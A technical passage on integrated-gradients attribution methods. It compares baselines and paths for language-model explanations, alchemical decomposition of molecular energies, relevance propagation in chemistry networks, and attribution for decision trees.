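1. Choose one output number. For a classifier this can be the logit of a class, which is its score before conversion to a probability. For a generated answer, Miglani and colleagues add up the log probabilities of its tokens.
2. Look up the embedding of every token and choose a baseline for it. Keep the markers at the start and end of the text the same in both, so that they score zero.
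3. Choose a path. On the straight path, every position is at e′ᵢ + α(eᵢ − e′ᵢ), with the same α for all of them.
4. At each of m points on the path, compute the gradient with respect to every embedding.
5. Average each token's gradients over the points, and take the dot product with eᵢ − e′ᵢ. This multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which gives one score per token.
6. Add up the scores of tokens that belong to one word.
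7. Compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

The sum in step 5 keeps the sign of the contribution and preserves completeness. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of a gradient vector, which needs no baseline or path. This length measures the largest change in the output that a small move of fixed size could cause in any direction. That direction need not lead towards another word. Because a length is never negative, it also doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the output.

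The baseline has as many positions as the input, so the scores can't explain the effect of length alone. PyHealth's default baseline replaces each diagnosis with an "unknown" code, so a patient with eight diagnoses is compared with a patient who has eight unknown ones. If the model predicts worse health for longer lists, that effect is already in the baseline output, and the scores don't attribute it to any diagnosis. A comment in one of the library's examples describes the default as a zero baseline, so specifying the baseline explicitly is safer.

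Changes made for display can also distort the attributions. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, looked for the words that make a text sound goal-directed. Their model splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, and adding up the pieces' scores leaves the total unchanged. But they also set a word's score to zero if it opposes the overall result, which makes the highlighted text easier to read but hides the evidence against the prediction.

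### What the completeness check can miss

If the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the usual reason is too few steps. PyHealth's default is 50, but its examples use as few as five. A programming error can also cause a mismatch, such as computing f(x′) with a different baseline from the one on the path. In both cases, the numbers are not the scores the method defines and aren't ready to interpret.

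Attribution scores can add up to the correct total even when the individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel. For example, the function ab(b − a) is 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Approximating the integrals with a single step, using the gradient at the input, gives scores of −1 for a and 1 for b. These add up to the correct total of 0, but the exact scores are −⅓ and ⅓. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual scores would reveal the error.

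More accurate integration doesn't necessarily find more influential words either. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, explained the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 300 reduced the gap in the sum from 8.1% to 0.7%. When they blanked out the 20% of words with the highest scores, the log probability of the predicted class changed by −0.98 with 10 steps and −0.94 with 300, so the words chosen with more steps mattered slightly less.

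### Zero, padding and mask baselines

The usual baselines for text are a vector of zeros, the padding token (which fills unused positions), and the mask token (which replaces hidden words during training). *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) recommends the mask token. It argues that training does not update the padding embedding, so that embedding could happen to lie close to a real word, while the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests that training may have altered the padding embedding. Whether training changes the padding embedding depends on the model.

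Enguehard tested three models on three sets of film reviews and measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed. Switching the baseline from the padding token to the mask token improved integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on short review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.251 to 0.445. Gradient times input uses no baseline token and scored 0.112 both times, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the gain.

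Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite. They compared zero, padding, mask and average-embedding baselines on four sets of texts, and the mask consistently did worst on tests of faithfulness. The differences were small but statistically significant, and the other three baselines performed about equally well. The mask nevertheless had the smallest completeness error.

Their model is built on RoBERTa, which is also one of Enguehard's three models, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning might, because training only on complete sentences does nothing to keep the model treating the mask as a gap. Neither study tests this, and I wouldn't assume the mask is the best choice for a fine-tuned classifier without trying the alternatives.

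Another common criterion is a baseline output close to zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured outputs of 0.05 to 0.08 for texts of 25 to 100 mask tokens, compared with 0.69 to 1.12 for padding. For a single token, the two outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. An output near zero is convenient because the scores then add up to roughly the output for the input being explained. But it doesn't show that the model treats the baseline as missing information, since a review with equal amounts of praise and criticism might also give an output near zero.

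### A model trained on masked text

The case for a mask baseline is stronger when training included heavily masked text. Models such as BERT learn by filling in words hidden from part of a sentence, so a text made entirely of masks is still unusual for them. A masked diffusion language model learns from every degree of masking. Its training draws a noise level t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with the mask with probability t, and teaches the model to restore the original tokens. If one uniformly drawn t applies to a whole text of 50 tokens, the chance that every token is masked is

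∫₀¹ t⁵⁰ dt = 1/51

so the all-mask baseline is a familiar input.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the outputs of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, using integrated gradients from the mask embedding to each token's embedding. They describe this route as "a path of states the model was trained on".

That description fits the two ends of the path but not the points between them. Their training procedure replaces whole tokens, so in training the model never receives a vector that is 40% mask and 60% word. They argue that the model has replaced tokens with masks countless times, but this gives no direct evidence about the blends where the method computes its gradients.

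Training did cover the inputs on Owen's diagonal, where each token is either fully present or fully masked. Averaging replacement effects over these inputs gives Shapley values with a mask baseline. Steerling's training draws a separate noise level for each block of text, so a single level across a long prompt is unusual, but any pattern of masks can occur. For this kind of model, the inputs in the Shapley calculation are therefore much closer to those seen in training than the inputs on the straight path are.

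### How language models respond to blends

In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) directly tested how models treat mixtures of embeddings. In one test, Backour gave the model a vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked what colour it was. A model that preserved the mixture would answer red with probability 50%. Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the model gave the colour of the largest component an average probability of 99.5%.

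Backour then blended pairs of words in 1,000 questions and measured how far the model's internal state had moved from one word's state towards the other's. A score of 1 means the state moves in proportion to the blend, and 0 means it jumps from one word to the other at the halfway point. Larger models jumped more abruptly. The score fell from 0.632 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.130 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and from 0.475 to 0.160 among Gemma 4 models. Networks of the same design with random weights scored between 0.57 and 0.82, so training accounts for much of the effect. The results fit the finding in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that models process a mixture almost like its most probable token.

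Such a jump makes the integral hard to compute. Suppose the output along a path is 1/(1 + e^(−100(w − ½))), where w is the weight of the actual word. The output rises from below 1% to above 99% between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. The total should be 1, but if we take the slope at the middle of each step, 10 steps give 0.13, 20 steps give 0.71 and 50 steps give 1.00. The completeness check would show that the totals for 10 and 20 steps are too low.

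The check cannot detect when a path passes through a different meaning. Marro and colleagues gave Llama 3 blends of "apples" and "bananas" and asked for the most common colour. Around the middle of the path, the model answered green, although it associated apples with red and bananas with yellow. When they asked whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no, whereas Backour found abrupt changes. How abruptly the output changes along a path probably depends on the model and the question.

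Such an intermediate meaning can shift credit between tokens that move together, just as the hump 18a(1 − a)b can. Both studies blended words with other words, so they provide only indirect evidence about a path from a mask or zero vector to a word.

The choice of output also affects how much the path bends. Backour points out that even if a network's final internal state moved exactly in proportion to the blend, converting logits to probabilities would distort the result. Suppose one word gives log-odds of 5 for "red" against "blue" and another gives −5. A blend with 75% of the first would have log-odds of 2.5, or a 92% probability of "red". Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability avoids this distortion, but not the bends inside the network.

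### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren designed discretized integrated gradients to keep the path away from meaningless blends of embeddings. The method replaces the straight line with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words. It builds the path from the input word back towards the baseline, at each step choosing one of the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table as the next anchor.

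The anchor then needs adjusting, because the method requires every coordinate to lie between its values at the word and at the baseline. The method keeps the coordinates that already do and sets each of the others to a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline, where m is the number of points. The adjusted anchor becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the original anchor.

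The two strategies differ in how they choose the anchor:

- MaxCount takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.
- Greedy adjusts every neighbour first and takes the one that moves the least.

For example, let the word be (1, 1, 1), the baseline (0, 0, 0) and m = 10, so that a coordinate out of range becomes 0.9. Two neighbours are (0.8, 0.7, 3) and (0.8, 1.05, 1.05). MaxCount chooses the first, which has two coordinates in range, although the adjustment moves it by 2.1. Greedy chooses the second, which the adjustment moves by only 0.21.

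The search takes time proportional to n × m × K, for n words, m points and K neighbours. With 25 words, 30 points and 500 neighbours, it examines 375,000 candidates. Each candidate requires a vector comparison rather than a model run, but each point depends on the one before, so the search cannot find all the points in parallel.

Sanyal and Ren report that, with padding as the baseline, their method beat integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People who saw highlighted sentences also preferred its explanations, but this shows only that the highlights looked sensible and doesn't establish that they were faithful.

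It is less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. For DistilBERT on the short review sentences, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell by only a third, from 0.344 to 0.227. Sanyal and Ren also tried choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. Random anchors achieved about 90% of the improvement in log-odds over integrated gradients on long IMDB reviews, and about two thirds on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They take this as evidence that being near any word helps. It also means the search for a suitable word contributed little on the IMDB reviews.

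The method also has trouble with completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Adding points to a straight path makes the sum more accurate, but adding them to a path between tokens makes the path longer. The gap between the sum and the output difference grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300. In a test with 30 points, inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but those midpoints are again blends of the kind the method was meant to avoid.

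Enguehard shows that adjusting the coordinates is unnecessary, because a path integral does not require each coordinate to move in only one direction. Without that requirement, the points could be the embeddings of real words, and only the segments between them would be blends. In Enguehard's tests with the mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized version in all nine combinations. This suggests that much of the discretized version's original advantage came from how badly the straight path performs with a padding baseline.

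Sinha Roy and Kundu revised the method by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and choosing a real word near each one. They also changed the baseline from padding to the mask. Their version had a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on the short review sentences, compared with 0.301 for the earlier discretized method and 0.248 for integrated gradients. But the 0.248 figure is identical to Sanyal and Ren's result with padding, and Enguehard got 0.445 for integrated gradients with the mask on the same type of model and the same dataset. The change of baseline could therefore explain the whole improvement.

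Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured much larger completeness errors than Sanyal and Ren did. The median error was 30% to 110% for the earlier method and 15% to 31% for their own, far above the 5% limit that Sanyal and Ren used. With errors this large, the scores do not reliably divide the change in output among the tokens.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, addresses a different problem. When all the words move together, a point halfway along the path is a sentence of blended words, whose meaning may be unrelated to the original. For each word in turn, the sequential method moves that word from the mask to its actual embedding while the other words stay unchanged.

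Write x for the original text and x̄ⁱ for the same text with word i masked. For coordinate j of word i's embedding, the definition is

SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ (x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) dα

where F is the model's output. Only word i's coordinates move along this path, so the chain-rule proof of completeness for integrated gradients applies to that word alone and gives

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

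This is word i's occlusion score, the drop in output when the mask replaces the word. Two model runs are enough to compute it exactly, without gradients or integration steps.

Enguehard states this equation as a form of completeness for each word, but still approximates the integral. The method then divides the sums by ‖SIG‖ to normalise them across the text, so the final scores are on a different scale from the drops. This number is the same for every word, so dividing by it preserves the ranking and the ratios between scores. In the function of two switches, with off as the mask, the drops are 5 and 4. Dividing by their Euclidean length of 6.4 gives 0.78 and 0.62, which no longer measure how much the output changes.

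Masking each word of a 25-word review sentence once takes 26 model runs, including one on the unmasked sentence. With 50 steps per word, the sequential method computes 1,250 gradients to approximate the same scores. Enguehard reports that running it with BERT on 2,000 longer reviews took around five days on one graphics processor, and suggests using 10 steps to save time. That still takes 250 gradients for the 25-word sentence and is less accurate than masking each word once.

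The equation explains the method's strengths as well. The scores depend only on the ends of each path, so the model's treatment of blends cannot affect them. The choice of replacement token also matters less when the rest of the sentence is intact. The table shows Enguehard's comprehensiveness results for the short review sentences:

| Model | Baseline | Integrated gradients | Discretized | Sequential |
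|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

With the mask baseline, the sequential method had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The test somewhat favours this method, since comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top words together and the method ranks words by the effect of masking each one alone. Enguehard did not include occlusion in the comparison, so the results cannot show whether using gradients helps.

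Like occlusion, the method misses words that can substitute for each other and counts the effect of a combination more than once. The scores therefore need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original text and an all-mask text, and a large gap between the two does not mean that the integration went wrong.

Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the improvement that Enguehard reported. With a zero baseline for both methods, the sequential version did better only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. On their shortest texts, the sequential version took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients. Those texts had at most 14 tokens, so direct replacement would have needed no more than 15 model runs.

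Madsen and colleagues define the attribution of an input token to Steerling's output as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, which is again an occlusion score. Their formula for integrated gradients specifies the path of the token being scored but not whether the other tokens move too. If the others stay in place, the formula approximates the occlusion score, which masking the token once would give exactly. If all the tokens move together, the formula measures something else. In the function of two switches, keeping the other switch in place gives 5 and 4, while moving both together gives 3 and 2.

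A path that changes one word at a time can satisfy completeness if each word stays changed after its turn. The scores are then the credits from a single order in permutation sampling, which can be computed without gradients. Gradients are needed only when several tokens move at once, and only then can the division of credit depend on how the model treats blends of tokens.

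## Attributing molecular predictions to nuclear charges and atom types

An atom's element is a category, like a word or a DNA letter, but it also corresponds to a number. This is the nuclear charge, the number of protons in the nucleus, which is 6 for carbon, 7 for nitrogen and 8 for oxygen. Real nuclei have only whole-number charges, but von Rudorff (2021) notes in *Arbitrarily Precise Quantum Alchemy* that the Schrödinger equation, which determines the energy of a molecule's electrons, is just as valid for fractional ones. Domenichini and von Lilienfeld (2022) add in *Alchemical geometry relaxation* that the lowest energy is continuous and differentiable in the charges as long as the number of electrons stays the same.

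Physics therefore determines the continuous extension between one element and the next. With one electron and one nucleus of charge Z, the energy is −Z²/2 hartree (a hartree is about 627 kcal/mol). It is −0.5 for Z = 1, −1.125 for Z = 1.5, and −2 for Z = 2. A term like 18a(1 − a)b, which is zero at both elements, cannot be added between them because the result would no longer solve the Schrödinger equation. The slope at one element can still give a misleading attribution. At Z = 2 the slope is −2, so gradient times input gives −4, twice the actual energy.

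This extension to fractional nuclear charges applies to the quantum calculation. A neural network that predicts the same energy usually looks up a learned vector for each element, and its output between two of those vectors need not follow the Schrödinger equation. Scores based on fractional charges therefore explain the physics, but they explain the network only if its output varies between elements in the same way as the calculated energy.

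### Dividing a molecule's energy among its atoms

von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld (2019), in *Atoms in molecules from alchemical perturbation density functional theory*, divide a molecule's energy by integrating its derivative with respect to each nuclear charge:

E(molecule) − E(reference) = Σ (Z_I − Z′_I) × ∫₀¹ ∂E/∂Z_I dλ

The sum runs over the atoms I, with charges Z_I in the molecule and Z′_I in the reference. All charges change linearly from their reference values (λ = 0) to their values in the molecule (λ = 1). The sum has the form of integrated gradients, with the charges as inputs and the energy as output, and completeness follows from the same chain rule. Wilson used fractional charges to interpolate between compounds as early as 1962.

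The reference plays the part of the baseline. Von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld use a uniform electron gas, in which the molecule's electrons are spread evenly through space and every nuclear charge is zero. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Fix the nuclei at their positions in the molecule, and keep the number of electrons constant.
2. Set every charge to a fraction λ of its final value and solve for the electron density. Repeat for several values of λ.
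3. At each λ, compute the electrostatic potential at every nucleus. This potential is the derivative ∂E/∂Z_I, so one density gives the derivatives for all the atoms.
4. Average each atom's potential over λ and multiply by its change in charge.
5. Add half of the repulsion between the atom and each other nucleus.

The straight path would also give the even split in step 5. The repulsion between two nuclei is proportional to the product of their charges, so it behaves like the term 4ab in the function of two switches, which contributes two points to each switch.

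In the nitrogen molecule, N₂, each atom contributes half of the energy by symmetry. In carbon monoxide, CO, which has the same 14 electrons, oxygen contributes substantially more than carbon. This agrees with a rough rule that ignores bonding. The rule sets each atom's energy to −0.5 × Z^(7/3) hartree, which gives oxygen about two thirds of the total.

In both molecules, the last 40% of the path accounts for about 75% of the energy. This is the opposite of saturation, where the slope at the input is too small. Under the rough rule, gradient times input would overstate the energy by a factor of 7/3.

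The gradient does worse at predicting the change from N₂ to CO, in which one nucleus loses a proton and the other gains one. The two nitrogen atoms are identical, so their slopes are equal and the estimated changes cancel. The rough rule puts the electronic energy of CO about 3 hartree below that of N₂. Higher derivatives can recover the difference. Von Rudorff, working with 1,000 significant digits, found that a Taylor series starting from N₂ converges to the energy of CO.

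### A failed completeness check

In *Transferability of atomic energies from alchemical decomposition*, Sahre, von Rudorff and colleagues (2023) applied the formula to 15 small molecules and compared the sum of the atomic energies with the exact difference. The sums were on average about 8 hartree too low. More steps would not have helped, because the software simulates a repeating box with a uniform positive background charge, and the derivation of the formula had left out both the repetition and the background charge.

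At each point of the path, their correction slightly raises and lowers one atom's charge at a time and runs a full calculation each time, so the software accounts for every effect of the change. This reduced the average error to 0.004 hartree but requires two more calculations per atom at every point. Even with 21 points, the error stayed above 0.0016 hartree, the limit chemists usually accept as accurate.

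For larger collections, they used only six points and rescaled the atomic energies to add up to the correct total. In a test on carbon atoms in 15 environments, rescaling raised the rank correlation with the 21-point results from 0.77 to 0.85. But after rescaling, the sum can no longer be used to detect errors, so a report should give the gap between the original sum and the correct total.

Symmetry provides another check. The six hydrogen atoms in ethane are equivalent and should have equal energies, but Sahre and colleagues found differences of up to 0.006 hartree, because the simulation box lacks the molecule's symmetry. They corrected for this by averaging the energies of equivalent atoms.

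### Two paths to borazine

A known extension does not determine how to divide the energy. Von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld show this with borazine, a ring of three boron and three nitrogen atoms with a hydrogen attached to each. They start from hexazine, a ring of six nitrogen atoms with the same number of electrons, and fix all nuclei at benzene's atomic positions.

On the direct path, three nitrogen atoms turn into boron and six hydrogen atoms start from zero charge. The other three nitrogen atoms keep a charge of 7 throughout, so the formula assigns them no change in energy. The second path goes through benzene, so all six nitrogen atoms first become carbon, with a charge of 6. Three of them then return to 7, and they receive a score because their charge changed along the way. The hydrogen atoms reach their full charge at benzene, so the second half of the path assigns them nothing.

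Both paths give the same total energy for borazine, but the energies of individual atoms differ by 0.016 hartree for nitrogen, 0.010 for boron and about 0.057 (about 36 kcal/mol) for hydrogen. Since the totals agree, these differences must cancel, so some hydrogen atoms must gain energy while others lose it.

If we leave hexazine along one path and return along the other, the total change is zero, but the atoms get nonzero scores. Each further round adds to those scores.

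The scores for the function of two switches also depend on the order in which a and b move, even when the extension is fixed as a + 4ab. They are (1, 4) if a moves first, (5, 0) if b moves first, and (3, 2) if both move together.

### Choosing a path by convention

Von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld use the uniform electron gas and the straight path for every molecule. Every nuclear charge then starts at zero, so no atom scores zero just because the reference already contained it. All molecules with the same number of electrons share one reference, which makes their atomic energies comparable. But methane has 10 electrons and ethane has 18, so comparing them involves two different reference gases.

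They acknowledge that this choice is itself arbitrary. Other methods divide the same energies very differently. The table shows how much each atom contributes to the energy of binding, in hartree, with negative numbers for atoms that stabilise the molecule:

| Molecule | Atom | Charge integration | Coupled-cluster calculation | PhysNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Carbon | +9.37 | −0.270 | −0.198 |
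| Methane | Each hydrogen | −2.53 | −0.089 | −0.109 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Hydrogen | −4.83 | +0.018 | −0.112 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Carbon | −1.13 | −0.358 | −0.201 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Nitrogen | +5.21 | −0.100 | −0.169 |

The coupled-cluster column comes from an accurate quantum method, and the software divides its energy among the atoms using functions centred on them. PhysNet, a neural network trained on more than 110,000 organic molecules, outputs an energy for each atom and adds them up. For methane, the three methods give totals between −0.63 and −0.75 hartree, but charge integration makes carbon strongly repulsive, while the other two make it attractive. The large scores that charge integration gives carbon and hydrogen nearly cancel, as the scores for income and taxes did in the bank's manipulated loan model.

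No experiment can decide between the columns. Von Rudorff calls the division of energy among atoms unobservable and useful only for diagnosis. A convention makes the numbers reproducible, but the evidence that they are useful is modest. Sahre and colleagues used their corrected atomic energies to predict the energy needed to break 1,325 organic molecules into atoms. The average error was 20 kcal/mol, comparable to that of simple statistical estimates.

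PhysNet's atomic energies come with the prediction, but they have two limitations as attributions. Training on total energies fixes only their sum, so a network could move energy from one atom to its neighbour without fitting the data any worse. An atom's energy also depends on information the network passes to it from other atoms, so it isn't the contribution of that atom's element alone.

### Interpolating between elements inside a network

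*Interpolation and differentiation of alchemical degrees of freedom* (Nam, Peng and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2024) builds a continuous path between elements in networks already trained to predict the energies of materials. These networks start with a learned vector for each atom's element. They then update each atom's vector over several rounds, using the vectors of neighbouring atoms, and add up the energies predicted for every atom.

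Nam and colleagues represent a mixture of two elements by placing two atoms at the same position, for example lead with a weight of 0.6 and tin with a weight of 0.4. Each atom keeps the learned vector of its real element, rather than a blend of the two. The two atoms don't exchange messages with each other, but each receives full messages from the ordinary atoms around it. The model multiplies the messages each sends to those atoms, and its energy in the final sum, by its weight.

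This construction passes two tests. The energy equals the original network's when one weight is 1 and the other is 0. The two energies are also equal when both atoms are the same element and the weights add up to 1, as they should be, because this only splits an atom into two partial copies of itself. A simpler scheme, which multiplies the weights of sender and receiver, passes the first test but not the second. When the weights are equal, each copy receives only half of the messages its ordinary neighbours send, and the computed energy rises well above that of either pure material.

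Nam and colleagues compared these schemes and vector blending on a path from CsPbI₃ to CsSnI₃, two crystals that differ only in having lead or tin. All three schemes agree at both ends, but blending produced large fluctuations in energy along the path, which the researchers attribute to vectors that have no meaning to the network. With their own scheme, the energy stayed close to a straight line between the two crystals.

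The intermediate states need not be realistic if they serve only as a route between two real materials. Nam and colleagues used them to compute the free energy of replacing lead with tin. This calculation is theoretically exact for the energies the network predicts, if the simulation runs long enough. Their results matched those of an established method except at low temperatures in one crystal form, where the crystal changed phase during their simulation.

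Using a weight of 0.4 to represent a material in which 40% of the atoms are tin is a stronger assumption. Nam and colleagues say that no theory connects the two, but in practice the weights worked fairly well. For cerium oxide with some of the cerium replaced by tin, the method correctly predicted that the crystal's dimensions would lie above a straight line, but it did not reproduce a kink in the experimental curve.

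Nam and colleagues also tested whether energies could separate materials with regularly arranged atoms from those with randomly mixed atoms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, energies from 40-atom cells with weighted sites scored 0.80. Energies from 320-atom cells, which are valid inputs because every site holds a real element, scored 0.95. They suggest that atoms of different sizes distort their surroundings in ways an averaged atom cannot reproduce.

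None of these experiments tests attribution scores. As with tokens, the intermediate states can affect the scores only when several atoms change at once. Nam and colleagues suggest that future work train the vectors to reproduce derivatives from quantum calculations, which would bring the network's behaviour between elements closer to the physics.

### The empty molecule as a baseline

Many networks receive an atom's type as a one-hot vector, and the usual baseline sets all such vectors to zero. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* for networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. They set every property of every atom and every pair of atoms to zero, so the baseline represents a molecule with no atoms.

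A network can give any prediction for an input it wasn't trained on, such as the empty molecule. If it predicted 0.9 for the empty molecule, the attributions to the atoms of a binding molecule with a prediction of 1.0 would sum to only 0.1. McCloskey and colleagues wanted a neutral prediction of 0.5 and found that they had to train the networks to give it. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 empty ones labelled as binding and 33 empty ones labelled as not binding. The networks learned to predict 0.5 for the empty molecule because that is the best prediction when two contradictory labels are equally frequent.

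Fixing the empty molecule's output also stops a hidden term such as c × (sum of the entries − 1) from shifting the total of the scores, but it does not determine how that total is divided among the atoms. The path still runs through molecules whose atoms are, say, 40% present, which never appear in the training data. A network might also learn the empty molecule as a special case, with an output that jumps as soon as any feature rises above zero. Gradients near the baseline would then account for much of the scores. Plotting the output along the path would reveal such a jump.

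The remedy has to be applied during training, so it cannot be used on a model that is already trained. It also makes two thirds of the training examples empty, so the network being explained differs from the one ordinary training would have produced.

McCloskey and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients were faithful and used the scores to look for faults in the networks. That assumption is not always safe. Matuszek and colleagues built a network that reliably detects one chemical pattern, but integrated gradients spread the credit over the whole molecule.

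Replacing an atom with another real one avoids partial atoms, but the resulting molecule may be impossible. For example, carbon normally forms four bonds and oxygen two, so one can't always replace the other. McCloskey and colleagues warn that when the molecule is impossible, the prediction may change because of the chemical error rather than because the original atom is gone. A chemist may have to replace a whole group of atoms together, much as Captum lets a user change a city and its state together.

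### Sharing out the prediction layer by layer

In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) argue for avoiding paths. They point out that integrated gradients work well only if every point on the path is a physically meaningful input. For a molecule, such a path may be unknown or not unique.

They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs neither a baseline nor a path. It runs the network once on the actual molecule, then works backwards from the output. Each neuron k passes its score R_k to the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions:

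R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) × R_k

Here z_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. Several definitions of this contribution are in use, and each gives a different propagation rule.

The function of two switches shows how much the scores depend on the rule. A small network can compute it as a + 4 × ReLU(a + b − 1). With both switches on, the ReLU receives 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the constant, so it outputs 1 and accounts for four of the five points. A rule that ignores the constant gives each switch two of those four points. Since a also gets one point from its separate term, the scores are (3, 2), the same as the Shapley values. A rule that gives the constant its own share assigns four points to a, four to b and −4 to the constant, so the scores are (5, 4), the same as gradient times input.

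The scores also depend on how the network computes the function. The formula 5a − 4 × ReLU(a − b) matches the function on all four valid inputs. With both switches on, its ReLU outputs zero and passes no relevance down, so both rules give the scores (5, 0). Layer-wise relevance propagation never runs the network on an impossible molecule, but its scores still depend on details that the valid inputs do not determine. A report that uses it should name the rule, just as a report on integrated gradients should name the baseline and the path.

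Esders and colleagues use a version that scores walks, the sequences of atoms along which messages travel through the network. The scores add up to the prediction. They measure how strongly two atoms interact by adding the absolute scores of all walks that visit both atoms and dividing by the total absolute score of all walks. This can reveal a joint effect that a single score per atom would hide, but using absolute values means that walks whose effects cancel are also counted.

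Esders and colleagues' most useful result is that the interaction scores showed a real difference between two networks that the test error did not show. Both networks were trained on the same 42-atom molecule and had nearly equal errors in the predicted forces (0.163 and 0.159 kcal/mol/Å), but only one gradually faded out messages between distant atoms. In the network without fading, the measured interactions grew stronger again at long distances, which is chemically implausible. When the networks were used to simulate the molecule's motion, 29 of 30 simulations stayed stable with fading and only 6 of 30 without it.

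When two other networks, SchNet and PaiNN, predicted energy, interactions between bonded nitrogen atoms scored as the strongest of any element pair in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues could not determine which network was closer to the truth. The difference could also come partly from the attribution method, because its scores depend on a network's internal structure, and the two networks are built differently. Replacing the same atoms in the input molecules for both networks and comparing how the predictions change would help separate these explanations.

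## Attributing the output of decision trees and mixed models

The networks discussed so far had a slope, even if it was misleading, but a decision tree has no useful slope. It checks a series of conditions, such as whether income is below 30,000, and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its slope is zero or undefined everywhere. The same is true of ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many trees.

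### Why sampled slopes fail

Integrated gradients normally averages the slope at points along the path. If software computes a tree's slope exactly, the slope is zero at every point, so every score is zero. Estimating the slope instead, by running the tree just before and just after each point, produces noise.

Suppose the output jumps by 1 somewhere on the path, and we estimate the slope at each of 20 points by running the model on two inputs 0.01 of the path apart. If the jump falls between the two inputs at some point, the estimated slope there is 1/0.01 = 100. Each point represents a twentieth of the path, so the score is 5. Otherwise the score is 0. The 20 gaps cover a fifth of the path, so the score averages 1 over all positions of the jump, but no single calculation gives 1.

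In *TreeIG*, Hentschel (2026) measured the problem on a tree with five thresholds, whose output changed by exactly 1 along the path. The estimate of this change was 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20 and 100 points, and 1.008 with 1,000. The errors were much larger for an ensemble that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa. For half of the houses, the gap in completeness was at least 100% of the predicted change with 20 points, 445% with 200 and 86% with 1,000.

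### Adding up the jumps

We can replace a jump of size Δ with a ramp of width ε. The slope of the ramp is Δ/ε, so the integral of the slope across the ramp is Δ however narrow the ramp becomes. As ε approaches zero, the derivative becomes concentrated at the threshold (a Dirac delta), and the integral over the path becomes a sum of jumps. If only one feature crosses its threshold at the point where a jump occurs, the whole jump is attributed to that feature.

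Hentschel's method, TreeIG, computes this sum directly for a baseline x′ and an input x:

1. Take a split on feature j with threshold c. Skip it if xⱼ = x′ⱼ, because the path then never crosses the threshold.
2. Compute the crossing point t = (c − x′ⱼ)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and skip the split if t is not between 0 and 1.
3. Check that the path is in this branch of the tree just before t. If it is in another branch, the tree never asks this question and the split has no effect.
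4. Subtract the output just before t from the output just after it, and add the difference to the score of feature j.
5. Repeat for all splits in all trees, and add up the scores.

Completeness holds exactly, because each jump starts from the output where the previous one ended. For classifiers, TreeIG attributes the raw score before it is converted to a probability.

A second version works without access to the trees. It runs the model at M + 1 points along the path to find the intervals where the output changes. In each of these, it moves one feature at a time to see which one causes the change. With Q such intervals and p features, this takes about M + Qp runs. The total is correct for any M, but the individual scores can be wrong if two crossings fall in the same interval.

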